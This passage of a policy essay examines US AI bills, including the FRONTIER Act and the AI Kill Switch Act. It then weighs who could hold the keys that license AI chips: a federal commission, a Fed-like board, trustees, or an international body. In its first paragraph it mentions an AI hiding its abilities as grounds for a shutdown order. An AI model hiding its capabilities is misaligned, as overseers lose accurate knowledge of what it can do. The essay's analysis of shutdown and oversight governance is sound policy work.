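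The other two main bills each give real power to one official. Under the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security, who would write rules for developers and license private organisations to audit them. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), an AI that hid its abilities or caused at least ten deaths could trigger such an order, and companies could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

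| Bill | Who would decide | Power | Party rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission Act (2023) | 20 commissioners | Advice | Half chosen by each party |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (2026) | Board chosen by five officials, including the commerce secretary | Tests and best practices | None |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | One under secretary | Rules and auditors' licences | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Homeland security secretary | Shutdown orders | None |

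Lieu sponsored a bill for a party-balanced advisory body and, three years later, one that would let a single decision-maker shut AI systems down. A shutdown order has to be quick, and a committee might tie. Chips with expiring licences create the opposite problem, because they stop unless the keyholders quickly agree to renew the licences.

None of the three bills from 2026 had become law by early December. PolicyRisk lists Warner's bill as S. 5061 and shows no progress beyond its introduction. The FRONTIER Act has been under deliberation since its introduction on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance* (2026). All three will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

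Two attempts to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop, failed in September. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act this way, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). On 29 September Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026)). That day President Trump met AI executives at the White House, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

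*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that negotiations between the parties had also stalled. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Maria Cantwell may return as chair of the Senate committee that handles the subject. Under her plan, the standards institute would set safety rules, and government and outside testers would apply them. Cruz, who chairs that committee now, wants a role for "independent judges" (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026), but the phrase doesn't specify who would appoint them.

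### An executive commission

Congress could give the keys to an ordinary federal commission with three members from each party, and require signatures from two members of each. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the president could probably dismiss any member at will.

Dismissals would cause the president more trouble here than they did at the FTC. Two Republicans could run the FTC alone, but if a president dismissed all the other party's keyholders, chips would stop receiving licences. The signing rule would therefore restore some of the protection that the ruling took away, by giving the president a reason to keep the minority's members. This is the best argument for party seats in an executive commission now that a law can no longer guarantee the minority a place.

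The president could respond by replacing the dismissed members with allies who belong to the other party. Presidents seem to have stopped doing this partly because leaving seats empty is easier, but under a party-quota rule an empty seat could stop the chips, so they would have a reason to start again. A Senate controlled by the president's own party might confirm such nominees. The rule counts signatures by party label, which can mean little, as when two Republicans on the Civil Rights Commission became independents.

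Removal at will would also let the president stop all the chips, even though the body would be designed so that no one person could control them. If the president dismissed two members of the same party, that party would be one signature short and the licences would run out.

A dismissed keyholder could still help sign. A chip would check the signature but not whether the signers still held office, so the dismissed member's share of the key would keep working until the others replaced their shares. Control of that procedure, and of the machines that hold the shares, would affect who can sign more than the statute would. If staff who answer to the president ran the machines, the president might be able to control signing without dismissing anyone.

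Opponents of party seats also have evidence that the parties don't divide neatly over AI. Lieu and Moran come from different parties, as do Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who drafted a House plan together. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the three most prominent proposals in Congress in mid-September to Kennedy, the Republican Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats and wants to ban superintelligence. A body with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still consist entirely of people who want AI development to continue at full speed, or of people who want it to stop.

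Supporters can reply that party seats are meant to stop one side from misusing the chips, and are more useful for that than for judging whether a model is safe. Republicans and Democrats may agree about how risky a model is and still not trust each other to decide who may use it. Forethought's report describes scenarios in which company leaders, heads of state or military officials use AI to seize power, and opposition keyholders have a direct interest in preventing that.

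### A body modelled on the Federal Reserve

Congress could give keyholders the same fourteen-year terms and protection from removal without cause that Federal Reserve governors have. But the Supreme Court based the Fed's exception from at-will presidential removal on its founding-era predecessors, and a chip authority would have none.

Congress could instead give the keys to the Federal Reserve's existing board. But the Court based its exception on monetary policy, which has nothing to do with licensing chips. A company that lost its licence could argue that the governors' protection from removal should not cover this work, and the lawsuit might put the Fed's independence in monetary policy at risk. That risk would give economists a good reason to oppose the plan, even if they don't care about AI chips.

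Even without the legal obstacle, long terms would make party seats less necessary. The Fed has seven governors, and one term ends every two years, so a president can expect to fill two seats in four years and a majority only over eight. Reserving seats for parties might also encourage governors to see themselves as party delegates.

But long terms protect the minority party only if the presidency changes hands. Democrats held it for twenty years from 1933, long enough for all seven fourteen-year terms to end. With a cap of four members per party, people from outside the president's party would have held at least three seats throughout, provided the seats were filled. People who worry about one party staying in power for a generation therefore have a reason to want a party-balance rule as well as long terms.

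Protection against removal also has a drawback that is more serious for keyholders than for officials who set interest rates. Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook was still in office ten months after Trump tried to remove her. A keyholder suspected of selling a key share to a foreign government could keep signing for just as long.

The body could suspend an accused keyholder's signing power while a court considered the case, but suspensions could also be used to stop the whole body from acting, as impeachment was in South Korea. Requiring votes from both parties could prevent this, though the keyholder's party colleagues might still refuse to vote for suspension, as party members often do.

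### Private or state trustees

The FTC ruling concerns people who carry out federal law for the president. Congress might try to avoid it by giving the keys to people outside the federal government, such as the trustees of a private foundation or officials the states choose.

Private trustees would face a different constitutional objection. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which some coal producers could set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency kept the final say. Trustees whose refusal was final would look more like the coal producers. They would be safer in court if an agency could overrule them, but the president controls the agency.

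The auditors in the FRONTIER Act would be subordinate in that way. The under secretary could revoke their licences, and they would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. Private keyholders on the same terms would add expertise, and perhaps some publicity if the government overruled them, but they could not keep resisting the government.

Chipmakers could avoid the problem by setting up a trust through contracts, without a federal law. Forethought favours contracts that let both the government and the AI company veto especially dangerous projects, partly because it considers such contracts relatively easy to put in place. The trust's founding document would specify who appoints and removes the trustees. However, a manufacturer that refused to join could sell chips without the restriction, and the public would have no vote on who held the keys.

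The case for party seats is stronger if state governors fill them. Republican governors could jointly choose three keyholders and Democratic governors another three. Each party would then choose its own representatives. Voters elect governors separately from the president, and the president could not dismiss the governors' keyholders. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal programme, so Congress could not force states to take part. But governors might volunteer for a share of this power.

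Several problems would remain. Governors want the jobs and taxes that data centres bring, so both parties' keyholders might be reluctant to stop any chips. A state with many data centres could also demand favours in return for a signature. Reserving seats for two named parties would exclude independents, as Delaware's judicial rule did. And a court might decide that these keyholders were carrying out federal law, which would revive the president's claim to control them.

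The case against party seats is strongest for a private trust, whose main attraction is that trustees owe a duty to the purposes in its founding document, whoever wins an election. If parties chose the trustees, they would bring in the partisan conflict the trust was meant to avoid. But Wisconsin's board of retired judges did not last long without a party to defend it. A trust set up by contract would be harder to abolish, but legislators could still prohibit chipmakers from using it.

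### Several countries

An international body would include keyholders whom a US president could not dismiss, a protection that no American institution can offer. The president would almost certainly still control the American keyholder, because conducting foreign relations is among the president's strongest powers and a delegate who ignored instructions would soon be replaced.

A shared system would also have to be worth keeping for the governments in it. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival powers. Each values the agreement at 1. Winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it, or a catastrophe that harms both sides, is worth nothing. If an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first country to break the agreement would otherwise win with probability *p*, that country does better by staying as long as

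*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, staying is better unless the first to leave has at least about a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie note that the result is sensitive to *W*. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, that threshold falls to about 56%.

The model treats each country as a single player with fixed preferences, but in a democracy an election can suddenly change *W*. A new governing party may care much more about winning than its predecessor, or think the danger much smaller. This is a good reason to give parties seats within a national delegation. If the American signature on any change to the rules required both parties' consent, other countries could trust that the agreement would survive the next election. The US Constitution similarly requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate for treaties.

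The same requirement would do harm if it also applied to routine renewals. Suppose three countries must all sign every week, and the American signature requires two members from each party. With the 90% attendance assumed earlier, the American delegation would fail to sign about one week in eighteen, even if nobody meant to block anything. Hospitals in Europe would then lose the use of their chips because two American members from the same party were away. A deliberate refusal by one American party would have the same effect for as long as it lasted, and foreign governments would have no votes in Washington to end it.

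Party quotas also wouldn't make sense for every member country. China has one ruling party, and requiring opposition signatures from some countries but not others would give the democracies more ways to fail. Parties don't last as long as states. Germany's FDP, for example, lost all its seats in the Bundestag in 2025. If each party had a key in the chip, the key could remain there after the party was gone.

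The countries themselves would still have to deal with deadlock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips whose rules have expired could fall back to a restricted mode, which would allow small computations and perhaps most uses other than AI research. A government's refusal to sign would then stop the development of new systems but leave many existing services running, which would make it a weaker threat. However, Aarne and Petrie consider this mode very hard to build into the first chips. Until it exists, letting one signature extend the old rules would be easier to build, but would risk secret extensions.

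Countries that are behind in AI may prefer the harsher version. Aarne and Petrie write that a power to disable much of a rival's computing would give them leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. An American party that wanted to continue at full speed would probably call this a threat. A party that wanted a pause but lacked the votes for one might welcome the foreign veto.
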